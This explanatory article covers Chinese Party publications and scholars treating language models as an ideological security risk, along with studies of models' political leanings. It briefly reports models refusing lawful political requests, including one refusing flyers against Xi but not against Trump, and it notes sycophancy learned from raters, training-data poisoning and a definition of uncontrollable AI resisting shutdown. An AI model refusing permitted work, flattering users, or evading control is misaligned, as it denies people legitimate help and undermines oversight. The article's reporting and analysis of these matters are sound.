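# Generative AI as an ideological security risk in Qiushi and Study Times

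## What are Qiushi and Study Times, and what does "ideological security" mean?

Qiushi (求是, "Seeking Truth") is the theoretical journal of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee. Study Times (学习时报) is the newspaper of the Central Party School in Beijing, which trains senior Party officials. Since the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, both have published articles about large language models, the systems behind such chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to produce language by prediction. Some of these articles welcome the technology. Others treat it as a political danger that can spread foreign values, distort history, and compete with the Party for influence over public debate.

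Ideological security (意识形态安全) is the Party's term for protecting its official beliefs and values from rival ideas. Party doctrine counts this as part of national security. English-language discussion of AI risk has mostly focused on other dangers, such as accidents, criminal misuse and, at the extreme, systems that people can no longer control.

### Who runs the two publications, and who reads them

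Qiushi first appeared on 1 July 1988 as the successor to an older Party journal, Red Flag. State Media Monitor, a research project that classifies state media around the world, reports in *Qiushi* (2026) that the Central Party School ran the journal for a year before the Central Committee took over as direct sponsor in July 1989. The Chinese edition comes out on the 1st and 16th of each month. Only Qiushi and the newspaper People's Daily publish in the name of the Central Committee. Qiushi's editors put each text through a process of five reviews and seven stages.

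China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, put Qiushi's circulation at more than 1.8 million in 2018. This is a poor measure of demand because provincial and municipal Party secretaries organise subscriptions to central Party journals as a political task, and Party dues and public budgets cover much of the cost. The journal's readers are mainly Party members and officials. A separate English edition, published every two months since 2009, is aimed at policymakers, scholars and media figures worldwide, according to China Daily's *Subscription* (2025).

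Qiushi Magazine also publishes a second theory journal, Red Flag Manuscript (红旗文稿), and runs a website, Qiushi Online. In July 2026 the website added a platform gathering theoretical articles from Party journals across China. An article on the website may therefore never have appeared in Qiushi, so it is easy to mistake such an article for the journal's view on AI. The company behind the website also has a stake in AI. State Media Monitor found that in 2026 it was recruiting a product manager to plan a large language model for Party theory.

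Study Times dates from September 1999. In 2016, the masthead on its website named Party and government officials at every level, along with intellectuals, as its main readers (Hsiung, 2016). The Central Party School is a research institute and think tank as well as a school, and Xi Jinping was its president before he became the Party's General Secretary. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that translates Chinese policy writing, describes the paper in *Original Source* as a place for authoritative analysis of Party directives. That is a fair account of the paper's purpose, but it does not fit every article. For example, Hsiung (2016), *传统文化是独特战略资源* ("Traditional culture is a unique strategic resource"), is an excerpt from a book about Xi with an American editor, not a directive.

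### What kinds of article they print, and how much each one proves

Leaders' speeches and articles rank highest. Xi's texts in Qiushi are often compilations. The issue of 1 March 2026, for example, carried excerpts from remarks he made between December 2012 and December 2025. The publication date is therefore good evidence of what the leadership wants officials to study now, but not of when Xi first took a particular view.

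Qiushi often runs an article by its editorial department alongside Xi's text to explain it. Alice Miller, in *Valedictory* (2018), her last article as editor of China Leadership Monitor, recalls that "editorial department articles" were once the most authoritative form of comment in People's Daily. The newspaper kept them for extremely sensitive questions, such as disputes within the international communist movement, and has published almost none since November 1977. In Qiushi they are routine and give the magazine's view, without signaling a crisis as the old ones in People's Daily did.

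The authority of pen-name commentaries is harder to judge. Staff writers sign them with an invented name that sounds like the institution or its role. Qiushi has used Qiu Shi (秋石, "autumn stone"), a near-homophone of its own title, and People's Daily uses Zhong Sheng (钟声), which sounds like "voice of China" or "voice of the center". The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), a guide for journalists, calls such pieces "quasi-authoritative", following Miller and the analyst Michael Swaine. Swaine later downgraded the Zhong Sheng articles to, at best, a prominent subset of non-authoritative sources.

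Articles by named officials and scholars come last. An official's article gains authority from the author's office. A scholar's signed article is weaker evidence of leadership opinion than a leader's speech because it states only the author's position. No committee has adopted it, and Miller raises the possibility that such writing has no political importance until a leader takes it up. Its publication does show that editors found the argument acceptable. Much of the detailed theory about language models and ideology comes from scholars, often in university or local Party school journals. Articles in those journals are not evidence of what Qiushi or Study Times has printed.

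### Ideological security in Xi's national security doctrine

On 15 April 2014 Xi told the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission that China needed a wider idea of security. Translators render his term for it (总体国家安全观) as "Overall National Security Outlook" or "Total National Security Paradigm". In his scheme, the people's security is the aim, political security is the fundamental principle and economic security is the foundation. Military, cultural and societal security are guarantees, and international security is a support. Officials have since added more fields, such as food security and biosecurity.

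Political security (政治安全) ranks first. It means "safeguarding the ruling position and leadership status of the Chinese Communist Party", together with the socialist system. The best short source is *The Total National Security Paradigm: A Study Outline*, a textbook of about 150 pages that the commission's office and the Central Propaganda Department issued in April 2022 for officials to study in groups. Political security is the only field with its own chapter, which the Center for Strategic Translation, an American group, published in translation as *Uphold the Predominant Position of Political Security*. The outline says that attempts to overthrow a government begin with ideology, and it directs officials to guard the internet, schools, and religious and ethnic minorities above all. It also says that in ideological conflict "we have no way to compromise and no place to retreat to".

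The worry is much older than the doctrine. According to the Center for Strategic Translation, Mao Zedong feared "peaceful evolution", a Western plan to change communist states from within, after US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles spoke in 1958 of speeding up such change.

Only scholarly work defines ideological security in detail. Tang Aijun, a researcher at the Central Party School, published an article on it in the journal Socialism Studies in December 2019, available in English from CSIS as *Ideological Security in the Framework of the Overall National Security Outlook*. Tang adapts the wording of China's National Security Law to define ideological security as a condition in which the state's dominant ideology is relatively free from internal and external threats, together with the ability to maintain that condition. Some Chinese scholars treat it as part of cultural security. Tang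 considers this incomplete and quotes the Central Committee's statement that ideological security is an important component of political security.

How would anyone know whether an ideology is secure? Tang offers three tests:

- **Function:** the ideology guides other currents of thought and does practical work, such as winning political loyalty, mobilising people and criticising opponents.
- **Social base:** the main social classes and most of the public identify with it.
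- **Apparatus:** the rulers can command the institutions that spread ideas.

Truth is not one of the tests, and Tang explicitly declines to settle the matter by "true-or-false judgments". A chatbot's answer can therefore be accurate and still count as a threat if it weakens people's attachment to the official view. The same reasoning helps explain the charge of "historical nihilism", the Party's name for accounts of history that deny or undermine its own.

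Tang divides the threats into external ones, chiefly Western promotion of "universal values", and internal ones, such as rival schools of thought and a market culture of money and pleasure. He also allows for threats other than ideas, including the platforms and vehicles that spread ideas. He was writing three years before ChatGPT, but a language model would fit this category. His proposed early-warning indicators range from falling trust in the Party's governance to complaints and "radical comments".

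Tang argues for more than censorship. He says doctrine has to persuade, and blames the Party's own ideological crisis before 1978 on a theory that had become hollow and lost touch with reality. He connects persuasion to discourse power (话语权), the ability to set the terms, concepts and judgments that others use. The Chinese term is ambiguous because its last syllable can mean "right", "authority" or "power". According to the Center for Strategic Translation, it became prominent in academic writing in the mid-2000s and entered the Party's vocabulary in the 2010s, out of frustration that China's wealth had not brought matching influence. Tang complains that foreigners, and some Chinese, describe China in borrowed terms such as "authoritarianism" or "capitalism with Chinese characteristics". He thinks people who accept these terms have partly accepted the judgments they imply.

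The Party promotes twelve "core socialist values" (社会主义核心价值观), grouped into three levels. The 18th Party Congress set them out in 2012, and Chinese rules now require generative AI services to uphold them.

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| The state | prosperity (富强), democracy (民主), civility (文明), harmony (和谐) |
| Society | freedom (自由), equality (平等), justice (公正), the rule of law (法治) |
| The individual | patriotism (爱国), dedication (敬业), integrity (诚信), friendliness (友善) |

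Several of these words could appear in a Western constitution, but their meaning is disputed. Tang objects to treating competitive elections as the only form of democracy. In his view, a language model that defined democracy that way would be spreading a rival ideology, even though the word is on the official list.

### How a language model is made

Arguments about a model's values often turn on where the values came from, and there are several candidates.

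Developers begin with a training corpus, the text from which the model learns. They collect web pages, books, code and other material, remove duplicates and much of the junk, and decide how much of each language and type of source to include. They then split the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or, in Chinese, often one or two characters.

In the next stage, pretraining, the model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token a probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The training program adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce the average error. The model picks up facts, opinions, and habits of phrasing and framing from patterns in the corpus, without anyone writing them in. The result, a base model, continues a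 text plausibly but is an unreliable assistant.

Post-training turns it into one. Developers train the model on sample conversations with good answers. People, or other models following written guidelines, then compare answers and mark the better ones, and further training makes similar answers more likely. Newer systems also train extensively on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming. During post-training, developers teach a model when to refuse, how to handle a contested political question and what tone to take.

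Operators can also add layers to a finished service that involve no training, such as standing instructions, a connection to a search engine, or filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

How a government might change a model's political leanings depends on where they come from. If they come mainly from the training corpus, it might want more and different Chinese text. If they come from post-training, the people who write the guidelines matter more than the corpus. A filter can stop an answer from reaching the user without changing the model's tendencies. In practice, the effects of the corpus and post-training mix, because post-training reshapes what a model learned earlier without erasing it.

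### One word for safety and security

English speakers usually distinguish AI safety, which is about harm from the system's own behaviour, from AI security, which is about attackers and national interests. Chinese uses one word, anquan (安全), for both, so 人工智能安全 can mean either AI safety or AI security. Matt Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, points out that the phrase can cover catastrophic risks, the cybersecurity of models, and control of politically sensitive content. He writes "safety/security" where the context doesn't make clear which is meant.

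Context sometimes shows which meaning of anquan is intended. China's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to carry out anquan assessments, which Sheehan interprets as meant to keep out politically sensitive content and content that infringed on citizens' economic or social rights. In July 2024 a major Party meeting, the Third Plenum, called for a system to supervise AI anquan. That clause appeared in a passage on public safety, near food, drugs and biosecurity, while the plenum's decision dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concludes that the clause concerned large-scale threats to the public. Without the surrounding text, a reader could not have told the two uses apart.

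In its strict sense, "loss of control" means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A system that copied itself to computers beyond anyone's reach and resisted attempts to shut it down would meet this definition. A chatbot that contradicts the Party on history does not meet it, since its operator can retrain it or switch it off. Nor does a fraud in which criminals use a model, because the criminals are directing it. Chinese writers also apply the ordinary word for loss of control, 失控, to rumours and public opinion. Sheehan found that when senior leaders called for "controllable" AI, the context for years suggested they meant sovereign control over the technology more than the technical safety of the systems.

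Because the vocabulary is shared, a Party article on AI anquan may be about AI giving politically unorthodox answers, AI systems escaping human control, or both. Does this political idea of AI risk displace concern about losing control of the systems themselves, or do the two coexist?

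## How is a language model said to become an ideological threat?

Chinese writers who treat language models as an ideological threat do not, for the most part, claim that anyone built them as weapons. They describe a chain in which ordinary engineering and commerce produce the danger. Different authors supply different links, and together they run like this:

1. The training corpus is mostly foreign and mostly English.
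2. The model absorbs the judgments in that text along with the facts.
3. Algorithms and commercial interests amplify those judgments.
4. Answers arrive in a neutral, personal tone that hides their origin.
5. Users come to trust the model over official sources.

For the Party, trust in a chatbot is a problem only if the chatbot's answers reflect the wrong values. A model that everybody believed and whose answers reflected the approved values would be an asset. The argument that language models are an ideological threat therefore depends mainly on the claims about the training corpus and what a model learns from it.

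### What the two publications have printed

An incomplete search of both publications' websites for 2023 to 2026 found no article from Qiushi itself or from Study Times that states any of these links in ideological terms. It found four pieces on Qiushi Online, all from 2026, that touch on at least one of the links but don't argue from ideology. Two are by the website's unnamed commentator, and the others are from Red Flag Manuscript and People's Daily.

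The closest is a commentary of 4 November. *Joining Hands to Build a Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) says that training data carries the languages, knowledge, historical experience and cultural expression of different countries, which comes close to saying that a model absorbs a culture along with its text. But its conclusion is about ownership. Since all of humanity supplied the data, no country or company should monopolise it, and poorer countries should have open models they can afford.

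Another commentary, *Let AI, This Swift Horse, Run Both Fast and Steady* (2026), appeared on 19 July, two days after Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It warns that "information cocoons", in which people see only what suits them, can trap users in a single view of the world. It describes harm to fairness, privacy and breadth of outlook, but does not mention the Party's beliefs.

Red Flag Manuscript's editors introduced a set of essays on 11 June with a warning about AI's "value misalignment" (价值失准). In the first essay, *The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?*, Yang Jianlei (2026) complains about technological dependence, saying that the core theory behind large models came mostly from the West and that foreign companies dominate the main software frameworks. Yang regards AI as a production tool with no value judgments of its own.

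The Party secretary and president of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences wrote the People's Daily article, which Qiushi Online reposted on 1 December. In *Accelerating the Building of a Safe and Controllable AI Development System*, Zhang Hongshi (2026) calls for governance of data at the source and rules on the reasonable use of training data. Zhang lists risks ranging from models' false statements to systems out of control, but does not list ideology.

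Xi has come closer to the point than any of these. *Shaping AI's Values with Humanity's Common Values* (People's Daily, 2026) quotes a passage from the same July speech in which he called for using "the common values of all humanity" to shape the values of AI. This assumes that AI systems have values or can acquire them. The common values (peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom) are the list China uses in diplomacy, which differs from the twelve core socialist values that Chinese regulators apply at home.

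The detailed argument therefore has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from schools of Marxism, local Party schools and a military university.

### How foreign is the corpus?

At least two Chinese experts have reportedly said that Chinese data make up only 1.3 percent of global large-model datasets. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025), a China Daily report, attributes the figure to Zhang Xi, deputy dean of the cyberspace security school at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) attributes it to Gao Wen, a former dean of electronics engineering and computer science at Peking University, citing a report of 24 March 2025 in The Paper, a Shanghai news site. Neither account explains which datasets Zhang or Gao meant, or who calculated the figure.

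The 1.3 percent figure is older than that, and it originally described the Chinese-language share of the world's websites. Wang Chuang and Zhi Jiaqi, researchers at the China Center for Information Industry Development, an institute under the industry ministry, gave it in *Promoting the Construction of High-Quality AI Datasets* (2024), against 59.8 percent for English. Their article also put the Chinese share of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, at 4.8 percent. The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026) also gives 1.3 percent as a share of the web, and credits it to W3Techs, a company that tracks how websites are built. By then English had fallen to about half of the web.

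The most likely explanation is that someone took a statistic about websites and repeated it as one about training data. No document shows that Gao did this, but the match is hard to explain as coincidence. An inventory of the world's training data would also be very difficult to make, because most leading developers keep the composition of their data secret.

W3Techs counts websites, so a national news portal counts the same as a small business's home page, however much text each contains. Much Chinese writing never reaches the open web. The Next Web notes that WeChat and Douyin, two of the country's largest platforms, do not share their data with outside developers. The Chinese share of Common Crawl is nearly four times the 1.3 percent figure. Developers also set the mix of languages in their training data, so a Chinese company can choose one with far more Chinese.

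Still, English dominates the text that is freely available, and good Chinese text is scarce. Zou reports Zhang Xi's view that Chinese developers therefore fall back on machine-translated and synthetic text. This would bring foreign material into Chinese models too. That matters because OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, so any influence on most Chinese users has to come through a domestic product. As Fu describes the worry, training data from beyond the "Great Firewall", China's system of internet controls, exposes AI systems to content that the Party does not control.

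Official policy is less hostile to foreign text than this suggests. A draft standard for generative AI, available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, would have required providers to add more foreign-language content to their training data. The officials trying to fix the shortage of Chinese text also do not treat it as mainly a political matter. According to The Next Web, the National Data Administration's June 2026 plan for validated training datasets covers fields such as manufacturing, energy, health care and self-driving cars.

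### From text to judgments

Li Dong, of the library of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, writes in *Reflections on Building a Chinese-Language AI Corpus* (2024) that the political stance of a model's answers depends mainly on the content of its training corpus. Li therefore proposes that the state build a Chinese corpus as a national strategy, keep its content in the "correct political direction", and open it to the public and to the world.

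The argument depends on the word "mainly". If post-training matters more than the corpus, a Chinese model trained on foreign text need not take on that text's leanings, and exporting Chinese text will do little to change an American model. Experiments on models' leanings can help show which matters more.

Early evidence suggests that thin coverage of China has effects, though less political ones. *China wants to shape what the world's AI knows*, a New York Times report by Pierson and Wang, describes a 2023 study in which researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology asked ChatGPT questions in Chinese. ChatGPT described the basketball player Yao Ming as the first Chinese woman to play professionally in the United States, and it confused the classic novels *Journey to the West* and *Dream of the Red Chamber*. These are factual errors and need not reflect any view of the Communist Party.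 A model that answered questions about Chinese literature correctly could still describe China's government in terms the Party rejects.

Chinese text does not always express independent opinion, nor does English text always express hostile opinion. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* found that 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web text, closely matched state-coordinated media. The share was 24 percent among Chinese documents with keywords about Party plenums.

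Nothing described so far requires intent, but some writers add an adversary. On 5 August 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a warning about contaminated training data. Zou reports that the ministry cited research in which 0.01 percent of false text in the training data raised harmful outputs by 11.2 percent, and that it described "recursive pollution", where false text from one model enters the training data of the next. Without a baseline, it is hard to tell from the percentage how many harmful answers a user would see. The ministry's examples of harm were financial manipulation, public panic and medical errors.

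Zhang Xi made the warning political, speaking of adversaries who inject content contrary to core socialist values. The example was foreign models that had produced separatist content about Xizang, the official name for Tibet. A model trained on ordinary English-language writing about Tibet would probably produce such content without any tampering, so the example does not show poisoning. Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University, told the same newspaper that deliberate attempts are usually isolated acts, not coordinated conspiracies.

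Writers on political education tend to be less careful to distinguish a foreign slant in a chatbot's answers from a state's deliberate use of the chatbot. *Application, Challenges and Strategies of ChatGPT in Ideological and Political Education in Universities* (2024) warns that the United States and other Western countries may use ChatGPT for ideological infiltration of students. The word "may" is appropriate because a state could try to do this, but a foreign slant in a chatbot's answers is not evidence that one has.

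### Algorithms and profit

The usual summary of how the danger grows comes from Wang Qianyi of Shaanxi University of Technology, whose *Mechanism, Logic and Governance of Ideological Risk* (2024) appeared in the journal of the Chengdu Administrative College. Wang writes that ideological risk originates in data, worsens in algorithms and spills out of models. In Wang's account, the force behind it is "the logic of capital", which produces a culture of constant entertainment, "digital colonization" and "digital fetishism". The last term adapts Marx's idea that people treat commodities as having powers of their own and forget the labour behind them. All three weaken the hold of the official ideology, even where the content is not political.

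Liu Weibing (2024), in *The Generative Logic and Scientific Prevention of Ideological Risk in the Age of AI*, divides the process differently, into the production, spread and acceptance of ideas. Liu attributes the risk in production to opaque algorithms and the profit motive, and the risk in spread to recommendation algorithms and "filter bubbles". The risk in acceptance lies in online subcultures, where Liu expects foreign values to seep in.

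Much of this vocabulary predates chatbots and fits them badly. A recommendation algorithm picks from existing posts, and a platform tunes it to keep people watching, so it can show a user one kind of material for months. A language model writes a new answer to a question the user chose. *The Ideological Risks of ChatGPT and Its Countermeasures* (Liu Haijun and Zhao Mengyi, 2024) lists information cocoons among ChatGPT's dangers. *Ideological Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Kong Dechen and Hou Yong, 2024) instead says that generative AI can help break cocoons open and counts this among its benefits for ideological work, although it also raises concerns about biased algorithms and manipulated opinion.

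Kong and Hou have the better case when a user asks an open question and gets material that no feed would have shown. But if the people who rate answers during post-training prefer to be told they are right, the model learns to agree with its users. That would amplify whatever a user already believed, Chinese or foreign, loyal or not, so it does not especially favour Western values.

### The neutral voice

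Several writers worry less about the content of a chatbot's answers than about the absence of a masthead or known owner, which a newspaper has. Yang Xiaotong (2025), in *The Ideological Metaphors of Generative AI*, argues that the chat interface, the training set, the algorithm and deepfake techniques all pass on the values of a particular culture while appearing technically neutral. In this account, both the product's design and its words persuade people.

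Three authors at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university in Changsha, go further into the mechanics. Li Jiahong, Huang Jia and Gu Juxian (2024), in *Research on the Issues of Infiltration of Values in Natural Language Processing*, name four routes by which values enter through ChatGPT:

- **Data feeding** (数据投喂): values come in with the material that people supply to the model.
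- **Self-weakening** (自主示弱): the model presents itself as modest or fallible, which plausibly lowers the user's guard.
- **Self-optimisation** (自我优化): the system improves its answers over time and so becomes more persuasive.
- **Language landscape** (语言景观): a linguist's term for the written language that surrounds people in public, here extended to a setting full of machine-made text.

The authors argue that all four make the infiltration harder to notice, and that values then harden through unspoken instruction, divisions within knowledge, and "de-practicalization", a loss of contact with practical experience. They recommend keeping what is useful in the technology and discarding the rest, answering rival values "tit for tat", and combining several kinds of regulation. They wrote for a journal of intelligence studies and aimed to help with intelligence gathering and the control of public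 opinion.

"Self-weakening" is the most original idea on the list. In most accounts, propaganda sounds confident, but a chatbot that apologises and admits its limits may well seem more honest than an official spokesman. Developers, however, have an ordinary reason to train these habits into a model that makes mistakes, because users who know it can be wrong are more likely to check its answers.

Balanced answers have attracted the same suspicion as modest ones. *Research on the Construction of ChatGPT's Discourse Concerning China*, which analyses ChatGPT's answers about China, treats the model's indirect phrasing and its habit of giving arguments for and against as ways of concealing a political stance. This reasoning is hard to test, because if a one-sided answer reveals bias and a two-sided answer hides it, no answer could count in the model's favour. The Party could object more coherently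 that presenting two sides of a question it considers settled already concedes too much. That objection does not require the model to have a hidden motive, and it fits Tang Aijun's view that ideological security does not depend on whether a statement is true.

### Why would users believe it?

Wang Zengjie and Yuan Jianwei, of a branch of the Henan provincial Party school, look at the chain from the other end and ask what happens to official messages. Wang Zengjie and Yuan Jianwei (2025), in *The Risks and Their Defusing Paths in the Mainstream Ideological Dissemination*, name five potential failures, each beginning in Chinese with the character for "lose" (失):

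| Term | Literal sense | What it plausibly means for official messages |
|---|---|---|
| 失声 | loss of voice | they go unheard |
| 失真 | distortion | they arrive in altered form |
| 失落 | loss | they lose their place in public life |
| 失信 | loss of credibility | people stop believing them |
| 失效 | loss of effect | they no longer change what people think or do |

Of the items on the list, only distortion requires the model to get anything wrong. Official messages could go unheard simply because people now ask a chatbot instead of reading a newspaper. Wang Zengjie and Yuan say that the risks are hard to see, contain or predict, and they call for an "intelligent defense line" made of Party leadership, control of the technology and better rules. They also want "supply-side reform", a term from economic policy that here suggests improving what the Party itself offers. *Research on Countermeasures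 for Governing the Security Risks of Mainstream Online Ideology* (2024) argues that AI, combined with the internet's older tendency toward decentralization, weakens authority.

Liu Weibing expects that the more people depend on AI and trust data, the more easily an ideology can pass as science, and then as truth. Liu argues this from theory, without surveying users on whether they trust a model over the Party's own media. The mistake about Yao Ming is evidence against such trust, at least for early models, since any Chinese sports fan would have caught it. Liu's argument becomes stronger as models stop making such mistakes, because people who find a model right about basketball, medicine and tax law will be more easily persuaded by its answers about history.

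### Can AI produce ideology at all?

Most of this literature assumes that a language model can become an ideological threat. Liu Weibing, an associate professor at Fudan University's School of Marxism, thought this assumption needed an argument. Liu's *Will Artificial Intelligence Generate Ideology?* (2025) concludes that people, not AI, generate ideology, through the way they use AI.

Liu starts from Marx's view that consciousness grows out of people's practical activity in society. A machine has no such activity, so what looks like thought in its answers must come from somewhere else. Liu traces it to how the model is produced. Annotators make the first judgments when they label data, engineers design the algorithms that sort and generalise, and the finished model stores the result. Marx used the term "collective worker" for the combined workforce of a factory, whose product no single worker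 can claim, and Liu extends it to mental labour. On this account, a chatbot's essay is the joint product of a great many people, who go unnoticed because the user sees no one writing it.

Liu gets some technical details wrong. Pretraining uses unlabelled text, so annotators matter much less at the start than Liu suggests. Liu also describes the output as determined by mathematics, but chatbots usually pick each word partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. Neither error weakens the main claim, because the unlabelled text is also a product of human mental labour.

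How does recombined labour become ideology? Liu describes three routes:

- **Ownership and purpose.** A company that seeks profit selects and labels data with profit in view, and its algorithms create wants that serve the company. The result is consumerism and a taste for endless entertainment.
- **General use.** As calculation spreads into politics and culture, people ask whether something is the case and stop asking whether it is good. Technical success becomes a reason to obey, an idea that Liu takes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas.
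- **Open struggle.** Rival ideologies compete to control data, algorithms and models. Since choosing and labelling data always involves judgment, Liu concludes that no data are absolutely neutral and no AI is wholly free of ideology.

Liu accepts that this last conclusion applies to Chinese models as much as to American ones. A model that the Party directs also reproduces an ideology, but in Liu's scheme that ideology serves the public. This is largely a matter of definition. Data in public use under Party leadership have a "public character" because the aim is to serve the people, and Liu offers no test that could show a particular ministry's model had failed in that aim. Liu gives readers who do not already accept the Party's claim to represent the public interest no reason to treat the two cases differently.

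If ideology comes from ownership and use, as Liu argues, then the Chinese text in Li Dong's planned national corpus is not enough to keep a model ideologically safe. A private Chinese company could train a model only on approved books and still, in pursuing revenue, turn it into a source of the consumerism that Liu fears. Liu opens the article with DeepSeek, a private company whose models local governments had begun to connect to their own systems.

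The most far-reaching claim comes near the end, where Liu expects AI to take over more and more work and people to come to see themselves as useless. Liu says they will feel ruled by machines, but calls this a false appearance because capital rules them. On this view, talk of machines taking over is itself partly an ideological effect, since it draws attention away from the owners. This is a reasonable account of unemployment, where somebody decided to buy the machine. It does not cover a system that its owners have tried and failed to shut down, because they no longer control it.

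## Do language models carry the political leanings these writers describe?

The argument that foreign training text makes chatbots a political danger combines three claims:

- Western models lean against Beijing's positions on contested subjects.
- The language of a question changes the answer.
- The training corpus, more than post-training, decides what a model says.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. Researchers outside China ran most of the tests. Many of the tests count refusals, which show what a model won't answer but don't reveal its political leaning.

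### Do Western models lean against Beijing?

Chen and Sun (2026), in *Research on the Construction of ChatGPT's Discourse Concerning China*, looked for political leanings in ChatGPT's replies to keywords connected with "socialism with Chinese characteristics", the Party's name for its system. They analysed the replies using a framework from the British linguist Norman Fairclough, which examines a text, how people produce and receive it, and the society around it.

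Chen and Sun found that the text contained narratives of authoritarian rule, human rights abuses, threat and conflict. They traced these to Western-dominated datasets, the way AI systems produce text, and American political and commercial ideology. They concluded that ChatGPT had become an "agent" (代理人) of American and Western ideology.

Their abstract mentions no second model or second country for comparison. A study without such comparisons can show which frames ChatGPT uses for China, but not that it is more critical of China than of Hungary or the United States. The replies alone also can't show whether a frame came from the corpus or from post-training. There is also no agreed neutral answer to measure against. The Party rejects the word "authoritarian" for its system and many foreign political scientists use it, so avoiding the word would also be taking a position.

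Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing models, because they can measure differences without first deciding which answer is correct. For *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) showed 200 images to four Chinese and two American models. Most of the images came from 12 politically sensitive topics, and the rest were controls. The researchers prompted each model in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese to describe each image and explain its likely significance.

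GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely than the Chinese models to use words such as "crackdown" and "reform" when given pictures connected with the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. Three of the Chinese models tended to present the event as necessary for social stability. The army did suppress the protests, so using the word "crackdown" is weak evidence of a model's values. The answers on Taiwan are better evidence of a leaning. Gemini used phrases affirming a Taiwanese identity, such as "Taiwanese passport", more than twice as often as either Alibaba's Qwen or ChatGPT. Western models clearly depart from Beijing's line, but to different degrees.

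The results differ when users ask for help with political criticism. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models, most of them American, for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict speech, including China, and 14 percent of requests about freer ones. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where no law required these refusals.

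Models differ widely from one another, which the averages don't show. In a Fortune article, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate …*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi but fulfilled all five for one against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for critical material about any country.

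Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more controlled test by asking models for help with lawful, peaceful political tasks and changing only the city names and the word for the government. Four American models refused 23 percent of the requests set in China and none of the otherwise identical requests set in a foreign democracy.

When the Board's models gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting governments that allow free speech, often citing democratic values. When they advised against protest in restrictive countries, they usually cited the danger to the user. Training a model to be cautious about users' safety could produce the refusals without making it favour the Party. Still, a model that will write a flyer against Trump but not against Xi does not fit the description of an agent of American ideology very well.

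### Does the language of the question matter?

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. They translated each pair of answers into one language and removed the labels. Nine research assistants judged which answer in each GPT-3.5 pair was more favourable to China's government. On 70 questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time. On 191 questions about other subjects, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance.

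A language model judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable in 69 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 73 percent for GPT-3.5, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions about Xi or the Party that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. These models are now old, but the team reports that it got the same result when it repeated the language comparison on the newest models available at publication.

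American models tend to give friendlier answers about Xi when asked in Chinese than when asked in English, which is close to the reverse of the danger that Party writers describe. The Chinese answers may still contain statements that no Chinese newspaper would print.

The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues also tested the models on 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of a language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government when answering in the local language instead of English.

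The language of a prompt also affects how often models refuse to answer. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that, when asked about political figures, Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. The Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, so a model does not always refuse most in its developer's language.

In Ryan and colleagues' image tests, Qwen running on an American company's servers answered 98 percent of prompts in English. For the sensitive images, it answered 80 percent in simplified Chinese and 65 percent in traditional Chinese. Baidu's Ernie did respond to a photograph of a Falun Gong protest in London, but its account changed with the language. In English it mentioned the Chinese government's persecution of the movement, while in simplified Chinese it warned the user against "cults". Shown an image of senior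 officials whom Xi had removed, Ernie refused to describe it in English and was most open in traditional Chinese.

The effect extends beyond Chinese and English. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) describes a test of six models on seven questions about Russia's war against Ukraine. According to an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, DeepSeek's answers were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points. Seven questions are too few to estimate how often this happens.

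### How do models built in China answer?

Three studies with different methods found Chinese models much more restricted than Western models. This suggests that a largely foreign corpus does not decide a model's politics. If it did, Chinese models should often give foreign answers.

| Study | Requests | Chinese models | Western models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* | 145 questions on Chinese politics, in Chinese | 10–60% refused, depending on the model | 0–3% refused |
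| Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* | 300 questions from a Chinese safety test, in Chinese | 41% refused or answered with reservations | 6% refused |
| Liu and colleagues | 72 political requests about China, in English | 86% refused | 23% refused |

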